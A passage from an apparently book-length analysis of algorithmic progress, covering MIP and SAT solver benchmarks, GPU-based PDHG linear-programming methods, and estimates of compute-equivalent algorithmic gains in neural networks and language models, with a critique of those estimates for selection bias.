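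The 62 percent figure has a weakness too, because it depends on the choice of test set. The MIPLIB 2017 committee admitted an instance to the benchmark set only if at least one solver of the time could finish it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. The solvers of 2020 were thus almost certain to solve nearly all 240 instances, and many instances that the solvers of 2001 found trivial could not qualify. If a committee had applied the same four-hour rule with the solvers and computers of 2001, every instance in its set would have been solvable in 2001, and the share of newly solvable instances would be zero. The share would also fall if the set included more problems that nobody can solve yet.

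A planner can't infer from the 62 percent figure what fraction of practical problems became solvable between 2001 and 2020. The figure does show that a large and varied group of real models went from impractical to solve to routine. For someone who needs one of those models, that matters more than any speedup on models that old solvers could already handle.

### New solvers on a 1999 computer

Koch and colleagues could not time new MIP solvers on an old computer because the vendors' programs would not start on one. SAT researchers mostly publish their solvers' source code, which can be compiled for old processors. This allowed Fichte and colleagues to compare new solvers on a 1999 computer with old solvers on a 2019 computer, in what they called a time leap challenge. The idea came from Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about MIP solvers.

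A SAT instance is a list of conditions called clauses, such as "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z". The solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them, or prove that none exist. Setting y and z to true satisfies all three clauses here. A solver guesses a value, works out which other values that guess forces, and backs up when it meets a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have also turned each contradiction into a new clause, so that the solver does not repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search. Learned clauses work roughly like cutting planes in MIPs, ruling out large parts of the search at once.

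The old computer limited the choice of instances. An early public collection was too easy, with a modern solver finishing almost every instance in under a second. Recent competitions had many instances too large for the old machine to handle. The team settled on a set of 200 from competitions up to about 2012, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per run, because PCs of around 2002 rarely had more. The extended version that Fichte and colleagues released in February 2021 gives these counts of solved instances:

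| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Virtual best of the three old solvers | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| Virtual best of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer did about as well as old solvers on the new computer. The best solver in each group solved 105 instances, and the averages were 92 for the new solvers and 91 for the old ones. With virtual best solvers, old software on new hardware solved 134 instances, while new software on old hardware solved 124. Fichte and colleagues see no clear winner but a slight advantage for software, and conclude that algorithms matter at least as much as hardware.

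A 2023 overview they co-wrote, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, cites the same experiment for a stronger claim, that algorithmic progress "dominates", but the counts do not support it.

The computers are twenty years apart, but the old solvers date from 2003 and the best new solver on the old machine dates from 2016. Thirteen years of software progress thus matched twenty years of hardware progress, which is stronger evidence for software's contribution than the draw alone.

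### A dispute over wrong answers

The original 2020 paper used a different set of old solvers, Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege, and included no check that the solvers' answers were correct. On the new computer, the old solvers solved 76, 71 and 93 instances, while the new solvers on the old computer solved 106, 98 and 77. The virtual best solvers of the two sets tied at 124.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call the experiment "bogus". They object to its small, unusual test set and its few solvers, but above all to its wrong answers. On the instance AProVE07-04, zChaff reported within a tenth of a second, without making a single guess, that a solution exists. Grasp made the same mistake, while all the other solvers found that no solution exists. Counting solved instances without checking the answers treats such an error as a quick success, and they thought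 that removing the errors would make the new solvers look much better.

Their complaint about the errors was right. Grasp had a bug that made it misread its input unpredictably, and zChaff had given nine wrong answers, so the extended version dropped both. But the replacements, Forklift and Jerusat, strengthened the old team. Forklift alone solved 105 instances on the new computer, more than any old solver had in the first version. The old team's virtual best rose from 124 to 134, and the contest remained close.

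The correction does overturn another finding. In the 2020 counts, the newer computer added 20 instances for the best old solver and 89 for the best new one, which suggested that new software benefits much more from new hardware. Much of that contrast came from Grasp's doubtful count of 73 instances on the old computer. In the extended version, the gains are 62 and 83. For the virtual best solvers they are 81 and 74, so the old solvers gained more. However, the new solvers solved 198 of the 200 instances on the new machine, so a harder test set might have shown a larger gain for them.

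### What the fourth measurement adds

Running new software on an old computer shows how much the software depends on modern hardware. MapleSat, which won the 2019 competition, nearly equaled Glucose on the modern computer, solving 187 instances to Glucose's 188. On the 1999 computer it solved 33 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat's developers had tuned it for the large, fast memories of modern processors.

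Fichte and colleagues also infer from the experiment that SAT solvers benefit from modern hardware only once they have clause learning. Besides the two teams, the experiment included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in one consistent style to represent successive generations of methods. A plain backtracking solver solved 6 instances on both the old computer and the new one. A version that looks ahead before choosing a variable solved 16 on the old computer and 19 on the new one, and a version with clause learning solved 30 and 98. A likely reason is that the simpler methods face search trees that grow exponentially. If each additional variable doubles the running time, a machine 20 times faster can handle only about four more variables.

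These are still counts rather than speedups, and a different time limit could change the winner. The memory limit may also have held back the modern solvers on the new computer, although a test with one gigabyte made little difference. Because the instances had to fit on a 1999 computer, the experiment can't show any gain on the much larger problems modern solvers were built to handle. Koch and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their test set was chosen with recent solvers in mind.

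Biere and colleagues did not test on old hardware, which let them cover far more solvers. They collected the winners of SAT competitions since 2002, along with two older solvers from 1992 and 1997, and repaired the source code where modern compilers rejected it or bugs produced wrong answers. They ran every solver on one type of machine from 2016, on 2,000 instances from six competitions, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Newer solvers generally solved more instances on all six sets, including those from 2002 and 2011, so the improvement is not just a result of recent competitions choosing problems that suit recent solvers.

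Progress was slow in most years, with larger jumps every three to five years. One came around 2006, when solvers began simplifying the problem before the search, and another between 2016 and 2020. Biere and colleagues acknowledge a stake in the result, since all of them had entered or helped organize the competitions. But they present strong evidence against the view, held by some leading SAT researchers, that the field had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades.

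## 2020–2026: Graphics chips, and whether solver gains are slowing

In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading LP or MIP solvers used graphics chips (GPUs). GPUs have thousands of small cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers at once. This suits dense tables of numbers much better than the sparse, irregular systems inside simplex and barrier codes. Six years later, Gurobi, COPT, Xpress, HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt all offered an LP method that runs on GPUs, according to Lu and Tang's *H-PDLP* (2026). The method, primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), came from image processing.

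### A plan and its prices

PDHG keeps a plan and a price for each limited resource, and corrects them in turn. In the workshop with 24 machine hours and 6 sheets of oak, the solver first makes more of any product whose profit exceeds the cost of its inputs at current prices, and less of any product whose profit falls short. It then raises the price of any resource that is running over its limit and lowers the price of any that is left over, though never below zero. If x is the plan, y the prices, c the profits, b the supplies and A the table of inputs per product, one round is

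x_new = max(0, x + η(c − Aᵀy))
y_new = max(0, y + σ(A(2x_new − x) − b)).

The step sizes η and σ have to be small enough for the process to converge. The expression 2x_new − x extrapolates the plan one step ahead, which keeps the plan and the prices from cycling.

The workshop starts with no production and zero prices, with η = 0.001 and σ = 10. In the fourth round, the plan reaches 2 cabinets and 1.6 desks, the look-ahead plan needs 6.5 sheets of oak, and oak gets its first price, $5. The plan and prices then spiral towards 3 cabinets, 1.5 desks, $75 an hour and $50 a sheet. Near the end, each round shrinks the error by only 0.6 percent, so each additional correct digit takes about 400 rounds. Simplex gets the exact answer in two steps, and a barrier method roughly doubles the number of correct digits with each step once it is close.

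But a round takes very little computation. It is two multiplications of a matrix by a vector and a few additions, and a GPU can compute thousands of entries of the result at the same time. A barrier method has to factorize a large matrix at every step, and many entries of the factors can't be computed until others are known. The factors can also have far more nonzero entries than the original matrix. In Lu and Tang's tests, Gurobi's barrier method sometimes ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes.

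Practical codes need far fewer rounds than the bare method because they rescale the problem, adjust the step sizes and occasionally restart. The best-known set of these improvements is PDLP, which is part of Google's free OR-Tools.

### On a processor and on a graphics chip

PDHG is rarely the best choice on an ordinary processor. In *State-of-the Art in Numerical Optimization Software*, Mittelmann (2022) ran PDLP on a desktop computer, and it took 12 times as long as the best barrier code on 51 LPs.

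Lu and Tang compared processors (CPUs) with GPUs on 383 relaxations of MIPLIB instances and on 49 of Mittelmann's LPs. The CPU codes had 16 cores and the GPU codes had one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. Times are shifted geometric means with a 10-second shift:

| Method | Hardware | Tolerance | 383 relaxations | 49 LPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi dual simplex | CPU | 10⁻⁶ | 369 solved, 13.0 s | 42 solved, 485 s |
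| Gurobi barrier | CPU | 10⁻⁸ | 368 solved, 8.8 s | 45 solved, 50.4 s |
| MOSEK barrier | CPU | 10⁻⁸ | 382 solved, 7.9 s | 43 solved, 171 s |
| PDLP | CPU | 10⁻⁶ | 373 solved, 24.2 s | 43 solved, 276 s |
| cuPDLPx | GPU | 10⁻⁴ | 382 solved, 1.4 s | 49 solved, 7.0 s |
| cuPDLPx | GPU | 10⁻⁸ | 381 solved, 3.6 s | 48 solved, 19.7 s |

cuPDLPx is a GPU version of PDHG that Lu helped to write. Its lead over barrier methods is large at the loose tolerance and still a factor of 2 or more at the tight one. The setup favours it somewhat, however. Lu and Tang switched off each solver's own presolve and gave all of them the same separately presolved models, which takes away one of the strengths of commercial codes. They also charged the full time limit for every failed run, including those that ran out of memory. Leaving out the four LPs on which Gurobi's barrier method failed would cut its average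 on the 49 from 50 seconds to about 27. The tolerances are not equivalent either, since simplex codes limit the absolute violation of each constraint, while PDHG codes measure the total violation relative to the size of the numbers in the problem.

In October 2025, Mittelmann put no restrictions on presolve, and the gap nearly vanished. COPT on a desktop processor solved all 65 of his LPs, with a mean time of 25.3 seconds. On an H100, COPT's GPU version solved 64 with a mean of 21.2 seconds, cuOpt 62 with 22.4 and cuPDLPx 61 with 41.1. PDLP on the desktop processor solved 50 with a mean of 421 seconds. The time limit was 15,000 seconds for CPU codes and 1,000 for GPU codes. If Mittelmann recorded unfinished runs at the limit, as testers usually do, counting each of cuOpt's three failures as 15,000 seconds would raise its mean to 26.7 seconds, slightly slower than COPT on the desktop.

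GPU codes have a much clearer advantage on enormous models. In early 2026 Mittelmann tested four of them on a newer chip, the B200, using 12 LPs with up to 250 million variables and a billion nonzero coefficients. Every LP but one was solved by at least one code, usually in under 20 minutes. Only one LP was solved by all four. On each of the others, at least one code timed out, had memory problems or failed in some other way. Picking the right code also matters on the ordinary set. In January 2026 the virtual best solver needed 31 percent of the time of the best single code, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*.

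### What the lost digits cost

PDHG solutions are usually less accurate than those of other methods. Rothberg (2026), in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*, reports that with Gurobi's default settings the worst constraint violation is typically about 10⁻¹⁰ for simplex, 10⁻⁸ for barrier and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG. Rothberg co-founded Gurobi, which sells all three.

Loose tolerances can make a solver report an optimal solution to a problem that has none. Lu and Tang built 334 LPs with no optimal solution, either because no plan satisfies the constraints or because the objective can improve without limit. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and no presolve, their own code, H-PDLP, reported an optimal solution for 41 of them. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it did so for 3. A constraint violation of 10⁻⁴ may still not matter to a planner whose demand forecast is off by 10 percent.

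Crossover can turn an approximate solution into an exact one at a corner of the feasible region, but it runs sequentially, much like simplex, so a GPU does little to speed it up. It also works poorly when the starting point is inaccurate. Rothberg had ChatGPT write generators for six families of large LPs, such as airline fleet and gas network problems, and compared PDHG on a GPU with barrier on a 64-core processor. Without crossover, PDHG was faster on two families, barrier was faster on one, and the other three were close. With crossover, which never finished on the gas networks, barrier was faster on two of the remaining five families, PDHG was faster on one, and two were close.

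PDHG's advantage should grow with model size in most families. On Rothberg's production-planning models, its running time rose with about the 1.05th power of the number of nonzero coefficients, and barrier's with about the 1.7th power. At those rates, a model with ten times as many nonzeros would take PDHG 11 times as long and barrier 47 times as long. The running time of crossover after PDHG grew faster than that of PDHG itself in every family where Rothberg could measure it. In *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* (2026), Rothberg tested whether combining PDHG with a barrier method could recover the lost accuracy. A month later, he concluded that no such idea had yet removed the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

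Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez report in *Using GPUs to Solve LPs*, a post on Gurobi's website, that PDHG beat the default settings on only 72 of 2,633 models in the company's library of customer models, and by more than a factor of 2 on only 17. They add that the library consists mostly of LPs that older methods can already solve. PDHG may help most with models so large that people have not yet tried to build them.

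### Credit that depends on the order

Trying to divide PDHG's speedup between software and hardware gives a strange result. These are the mean times on the 49 LPs from Lu and Tang's test:

| | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier (Gurobi) | 50.4 s | not tested |
| PDHG (PDLP on the CPU, cuPDLPx at 10⁻⁸ on the GPU) | 276 s | 19.7 s |

The total speedup is a factor of 2.6. If the software changes first, the new method makes solving 5.5 times slower on the processor (a machine-independent speedup of 0.18), and the GPU then makes it 14 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 281 percent of the gain and software for minus 181 percent, although the GPU is useful only because of the new method.

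If the hardware changes first, the split of credit between hardware and software depends on how fast a barrier method runs on a GPU. Nobody could measure this in 2020, but NVIDIA has since released a library for factorizing sparse matrices on its GPUs. Touretzky and two colleagues tried it on the relaxation of a timetabling model with 923,564 variables. The barrier method took half as long on the GPU as on one server processor, but only 7 percent less time than on a stronger one. If a 7 percent cut were typical of the 49 LPs, hardware would get about 8 percent of the credit and software 92 percent.

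Some of the factor of 14 comes from software, since cuPDLPx is a newer program than PDLP. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report in *cuPDLP+* that new restart and step-size rules made an earlier GPU code 2 to 4 times faster on the MIPLIB relaxations. If those rules helped as much on a CPU, PDHG would take 69 to 138 seconds there, still slower than barrier.

In earlier decades, old and new methods both ran faster on each new generation of processors, so the interaction between software and hardware was only a correction to the main result. With PDHG, the interaction accounts for nearly the whole gain. Separate factors for software and hardware cannot describe it, so it is most informative to report the four running times, for the old and new methods on the old and new hardware, and mark the one that is missing.

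### The tasks change too

Mittelmann's tables used to have separate benchmarks for simplex and barrier codes, a division that made less sense once solvers mixed methods and PDHG arrived. Between October 2022 and autumn 2023, he replaced them with two tasks on a common set of 65 LPs, both open to any method. One task is to find a feasible point, meaning a plan and prices that satisfy their constraints and have matching objective values, within a tolerance. The other is to find an optimal basic solution, which is an exact corner of the feasible region.

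The extra time needed to reach a corner rather than a feasible point depends heavily on the solver. COPT took 52 percent longer, while MOSEK took 246 percent longer. A 2022 barrier time therefore doesn't belong in the same series as a 2025 feasible-point time, even for the same solver.

In 2026 GAMS, which sells modelling software, introduced MIPfeas, a benchmark for MIPs that does not require solvers to prove optimality and scores only the solutions they find. Each solver gets 10 minutes on each of the 233 instances, and its score on an instance is its average penalty over those 600 seconds. The penalty is 2 until the solver finds a valid solution, and after that it is usually the solution's relative distance from the optimum, which is at most 1. For example, a solver that finds nothing for one minute, stays 10 percent away from the optimum for the next four and then finds it scores (60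 × 2 + 240 × 0.1)/600 = 0.24.

The ranking in October 2026 was quite different from a ranking by proofs:

| Solver | Mean score (lower is better) | Proven optimal |
|---|---|---|
| cuOpt, with a GPU | 0.0088 | 86 |
| ReXi, a research code built on SCIP | 0.0103 | 113 |
| Average of COPT, CPLEX and Xpress | 0.0122 | 180 |
| HiGHS | 0.0447 | 128 |
| SCIP | 0.0609 | 82 |

GAMS published only combined results for the three commercial solvers because licences restrict comparisons. All of them ran on one small NVIDIA machine, but the rules are still changing. GAMS disclosed in November that in October most solvers had used 10 threads and cuOpt had used 20. It then let most solvers choose their own thread count.

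### Annual rates

Published speedups for MIP software have fallen from tens of thousands to single or double digits, which looks like a sharp slowdown. The periods differ in length, so the figures need converting to annual rates. A speedup of S over n years corresponds to a yearly factor of S^(1/n):

| Software and period | Speedup | How measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, 1991–2007 | 29,530 | chained | 90% |
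| CPLEX, 1991–2007 | 67.9 | direct | 30% |
| CPLEX, 1997–2002 | 12 | direct | 64% |
| CPLEX, 2002–2012 | 4.71 | direct | 17% |
| Gurobi, 2009–2015 | 38.6 | chained | about 80% |
| Best commercial solvers, 2001–2020 | 50 | direct, only instances that both generations solved | 22% |

The apparent drop from 90 percent to 17 and 22 percent is mostly due to a change of method, because the first figure is a chained speedup and the other two are direct. The chained rate fell only from 90 percent to about 80, and the long-run direct rate fell from 30 percent to 22.

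The direct figures can't simply be compared with one another either, because the two studies measured different things. The factor of 50 by 2020 describes the best of several vendors' solvers and leaves out instances that the old solvers could not finish, while the factor of 4.71 by 2012 covers only CPLEX and includes such instances. Dividing the first by the second gives a factor of about 11, or 34 percent a year after 2012. That would be a strong acceleration, but it more likely reflects the differences in measurement.

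The two shorter CPLEX comparisons are the most alike, because teams close to the product ran both on large collections of customer models. They suggest that progress slowed after 2002. But the earlier period includes version 6.5, which put decades of unused theory into one release, so that period is a poor baseline for normal progress.

The algorithms in LP software improved quickly until 2004 and then hardly at all for about a decade. They had stalled in a similar way before barrier methods and dual simplex arrived.

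For releases since 2024, developers supply most of the figures, and these can be far from the average speedup. NVIDIA advertises that cuOpt is more than 5,000 times faster than CPU solvers, but on Mittelmann's 65 LPs it was 1.1 times faster than the best CPU solver. GAMS compared two versions of cuOpt on the same chip and found that its mean MIPfeas score, where lower is better, fell from 0.0887 in version 26.02 to 0.0426 in version 26.04. That is a big improvement in two months, but cuOpt is a young product, and a halved score does not mean that the solver runs twice as fast.

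Newer commercial solvers were also improving quickly. On Mittelmann's MIP benchmark, run on the same processor, COPT's average time fell from 2.34 times Gurobi's in October 2022 to 1.54 times a year later, and the number of instances it solved rose from 195 to 212 out of 240. Gurobi rose from 224 to 227, but by then the test set left it little room to show progress.

### Fewer models per idea

Koch and colleagues expected diminishing returns, however speedups are averaged, because in their experience each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of instances than earlier ones did. If an idea makes half of all instances ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest, the geometric mean speedup is 10^0.5, or 3.2. If it does the same for only 7 percent, the mean speedup is 1.17. Sustaining gains of 17 percent a year would therefore take one such idea every year. Koch and colleagues still saw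 significant algorithmic improvements in every release up to 2020.

They were more pessimistic about hardware, since even a time limit 12 times longer had let the old solvers finish only 14 more instances. Far more computing power has a similarly modest effect. Huang and colleagues report that a parallel version of SCIP, running on up to 80,000 supercomputer cores, solved 14 previously unsolved instances from two editions of MIPLIB. Search trees grow so fast that extra cores mostly shorten runs that would have finished anyway.

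GPUs have not yet changed this for MIPs. PDHG can solve the first relaxation of a very large model quickly, but it doesn't produce the exact corner that dual simplex needs to restart after each branching step. The nodes of a search tree also need different computations at the same time, while a GPU works best when all its cores do the same thing. In MIPfeas, the GPU helped cuOpt find good solutions early, but cuOpt proved optimality for less than half as many instances as the commercial solvers did on average.

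## 2020–2026: Estimating algorithmic progress in machine learning from published models

When two solvers both prove that a plan is optimal, they have done the same job, so the ratio of their times is a fair comparison. Neural network training has no such endpoint. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples, and the developers decide when to stop. A record score can therefore come from a better method or just from a longer run that used more computation.

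To separate the two, researchers fix a score and count the training computation that each method needs to reach it. They count floating-point operations, mostly additions and multiplications, because that number hardly depends on the chip. If a new method reaches the score with a tenth of the operations, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Counting operations serves the same purpose as testing solvers on a common machine, but it misses gains from software that keeps a chip busier or uses less precise numbers.

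### Matching AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* applied this method to AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories, and the right category was among its top five predictions 79.1 percent of the time. They then trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, until each one matched that accuracy. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the photographs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes with half as many operations per pass, so training it took about 44 times less computation. At that rate, the computation required halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

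The 44-fold gain depends on where the target lies. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The gain also depends on the training recipe. Many of the later networks reached AlexNet's score at exactly the 31st pass, when the standard recipe abruptly makes the corrections ten times smaller. Hernandez and Brown replaced this drop with a gradual one for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The unequal treatment is defensible, since only AlexNet's developers had tuned a network for that score, but nobody knows how much less compute AlexNet would have needed with the same adjustment.

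With a harder target, the score of the 2015 network ResNet-50, the gain was a factor of 10 in four years, which is nearly the same annual rate. In machine translation, it was a factor of 61 in three years. The research group Epoch AI used a different method, fitting a statistical model to a hundred image networks, and found a much faster rate even for the ImageNet photographs. Its paper *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computation every nine months, which compounds to a factor of more than 600 over seven years.

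Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate of 44 was too low. No network before AlexNet had reached its score, so the work that first made that score possible has no earlier compute figure to compare with. Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty with the 149 MIPs that no 2001 solver could finish. Hernandez and Brown argue that such first-time achievements might be worth a factor of 100 or more, but they did not measure this.

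### A solver precedent with the wrong scoring

To show that such rates had precedent, Hernandez and Brown plotted Bixby's MIP results and found that speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a total factor of nearly 700,000. Bixby took the geometric mean of the speedups between each pair of successive releases and multiplied these means. Hernandez and Brown wrongly describe the score as the total time spent on all problems in the benchmark, with 30,000 seconds recorded for each unfinished run.

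Total solution time would show far less improvement than that curve. CPLEX 11.0 left about a third of the models unfinished in 2007, so its total was at least about a third of the largest total any release could have had. By this measure, the improvement from 1991 to 2007 would be at most a factor of about 3, compared with Bixby's chained figure of 29,530.

The mistake also undermines Hernandez and Brown's view that the time limit makes the trend conservative. The limit would make a total speedup conservative, but a chained figure can also come out too high. Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last CPLEX releases, which understates the speedup, gives a doubling every 32 months, slower than Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown did warn readers that Bixby ran a solver company and had a reason to show progress.

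### 231 language models and one equation

Estimating progress by matching one old score uses only a few networks, while a regression can use all the published results, including those from models not trained to the same target.

Language models predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of one. Their loss measures how badly they do this. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected perplexities on three standard test sets, two of them drawn from Wikipedia, for about 410 models. Around 231 of these came with enough information about their size and training data, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. In simple form, the equation they fitted is

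L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text and t the publication date in years. The first term is the error from the model's finite size, and the second is the error from finite data. The rates of progress are a and b, so a model published a year later behaves as if it had e^a times as many parameters and e^b times as much text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the computation needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

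The fitted values are about 0.06 for a and 0.9 for b, so the yearly factor is e^0.96, or 2.6, and the required computation halves in a little under nine months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation many times to resampled data and report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which the first author, Anson Ho, wrote in February 2026, uses updated data and gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, or halving times between about 21 months and 2 months.

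Nearly all of the gain seems to come through b, which would mean that later models mainly made better use of their training text. However, the data can't reliably separate a from b. In the resampled fits, a high value of one goes with a low value of the other, and only their sum stays clearly positive. The equation also doesn't distinguish better algorithms from better text, so a developer who filters out junk before training will appear to have made an algorithmic advance.

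The estimate is also fragile because, in this fit, the loss falls only with about the twentieth root of computation, so doubling the computation lowers the loss by just 3.4 percent. Anything else that lowers the measured loss by 3.4 percent therefore counts as a doubling of computation. Ho and colleagues found that allowing for differences in how papers split text into tokens changed the estimate little. Later models also use more of the preceding text when they make a prediction. By a rough calculation, that alone could lower the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as all algorithmic progress does.

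### Where 22,000 comes from

The most quoted figure from this work is that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms gave language models the same improvement as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, who retrained older methods to find the source of the gain, date it to 2012–2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues start in 2014 because their earliest model with known training computation is from that year.

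The 22,000 figure comes from compounding a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. Nobody observed a gain that large, and Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000. Their preferred fit has a halving time of 8.4 months, which gives only about 7,400 over the same period, and the ends of its 95 percent interval give about 17 million and about 190.

As a check, they also looked for models that matched an earlier model's score with less computation. The computation needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. They preferred the regression partly because the choice of target can change the estimated rate by a factor of 2.5.

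Compounding also assumes that a better method saves the same share of computation at every scale, but some improvements save more at larger scales, so no single multiplier describes them. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance cuts computation by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022. Hernandez and Brown also assumed a constant saving when they multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs and concluded that effective computation had grown 7.5 million-fold. They had measured the 25-fold gain on networks that reach a 2012 score.

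Even a famous invention's contribution is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design used in most language models since 2017, had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 over earlier designs, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the improvement between better methods and larger runs. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. The usual way of dividing a solver's speedup between software and hardware does the same with two factors and two orders. By Shapley value, methods account for 41 percent of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7 percent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. A cruder calculation multiplies the 22,000-fold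 gain from methods by a million-fold growth in computation, and gives methods 42 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The results differ partly because the Shapley values divide the fall in perplexity, while the cruder calculation divides the growth in effective computation.

### When better developers spend differently

The equation assumes that all models from the same year were built with equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers decide how much computation to use after seeing how good their methods are, for instance in small trials. The data include the amount of computation but not the quality of the methods, so a regression can attribute the effect of better methods to computation.

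In a simple example, two labs each double the quality of their methods and quadruple their computation every year. The better lab's methods are always twice as good as the other's. A lab's result is its computation multiplied by the quality of its methods, so the true gain from better methods is a factor of 2 a year.

| | Quality | Result if the better lab spends more | Result if the better lab spends less |
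|---|---|---|---|
| Worse lab, year 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Better lab, year 1 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Worse lab, year 2 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
| Better lab, year 2 | 4 | 16 × 4 = 64 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

If the better lab spends more, 4 units of computation give a result of 8 in both years, and a regression finds no progress. If the better lab spends less, 4 units give a result of 4 in the first year and 16 in the second. Within each year, quadrupling the computation also seems only to double the result. At that rate, a result four times better would take 16 times the computation, so the regression estimates a 16-fold gain per year.

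Whitfill proves more generally that estimates come out too low if better methods go with more spending, and too high if they go with less. Either seems possible. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company that already leads because of good methods has less reason to pay for a huge training run.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much method quality varies within a year, which Whitfill had to assume, so they mainly show that the error can be large in either direction.

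Whitfill also gives tentative evidence that the estimate by Ho and colleagues is too high. The exponent β, which describes how quickly more data lowers the loss, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues found 0.04. They calculate the yearly rate by dividing a coefficient by β, so if the experimental value is right, their rate is about nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. Data efficiency would then have improved about 1.1-fold a year instead of about 2.5-fold.

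The two exponents may not be comparable, though. The experiments allow for a floor, a loss that no amount of data can remove, and the 0.37 describes how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.8. Doubling the data removes 23 percent of the 0.2 above the floor, which is only 2.3 percent of the whole loss. In an equation without a floor, this looks like an exponent of about 0.03. But a year of progress would look smaller in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two would be about right and there would be no ninefold error. Ho and colleagues did try adding a floor and got similar exponents, but they report that their data determine the floor poorly, so this test is weak evidence. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument" and lists it as only suggestive.

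### The reply

In the February 2026 post, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still held that the training computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, mainly because different methods and case studies support this conclusion. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a broad knowledge test, which implies a gain of a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages that the 2024 study left out, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

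The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because Whitfill's objection applies to nearly every estimate that relies on published models. Some of the agreeing figures also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months together. The first comes from the regression on perplexities, the second from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third from the price of running finished models. The costs of training and running a model can fall at different rates.

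In their joint post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have already learned much of what they can from existing data, and that the next gains in knowledge will come from controlled experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

A measure with a fixed target needs a test that stays useful, and machine learning tests become outdated faster than editions of MIPLIB. According to Hernandez and Brown, programs took 15 years to match human performance on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), 7 years on ImageNet and 9 months on GLUE (a set of language tasks from 2018). Perplexity on Wikipedia articles stays useful for longer, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can write software.

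Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

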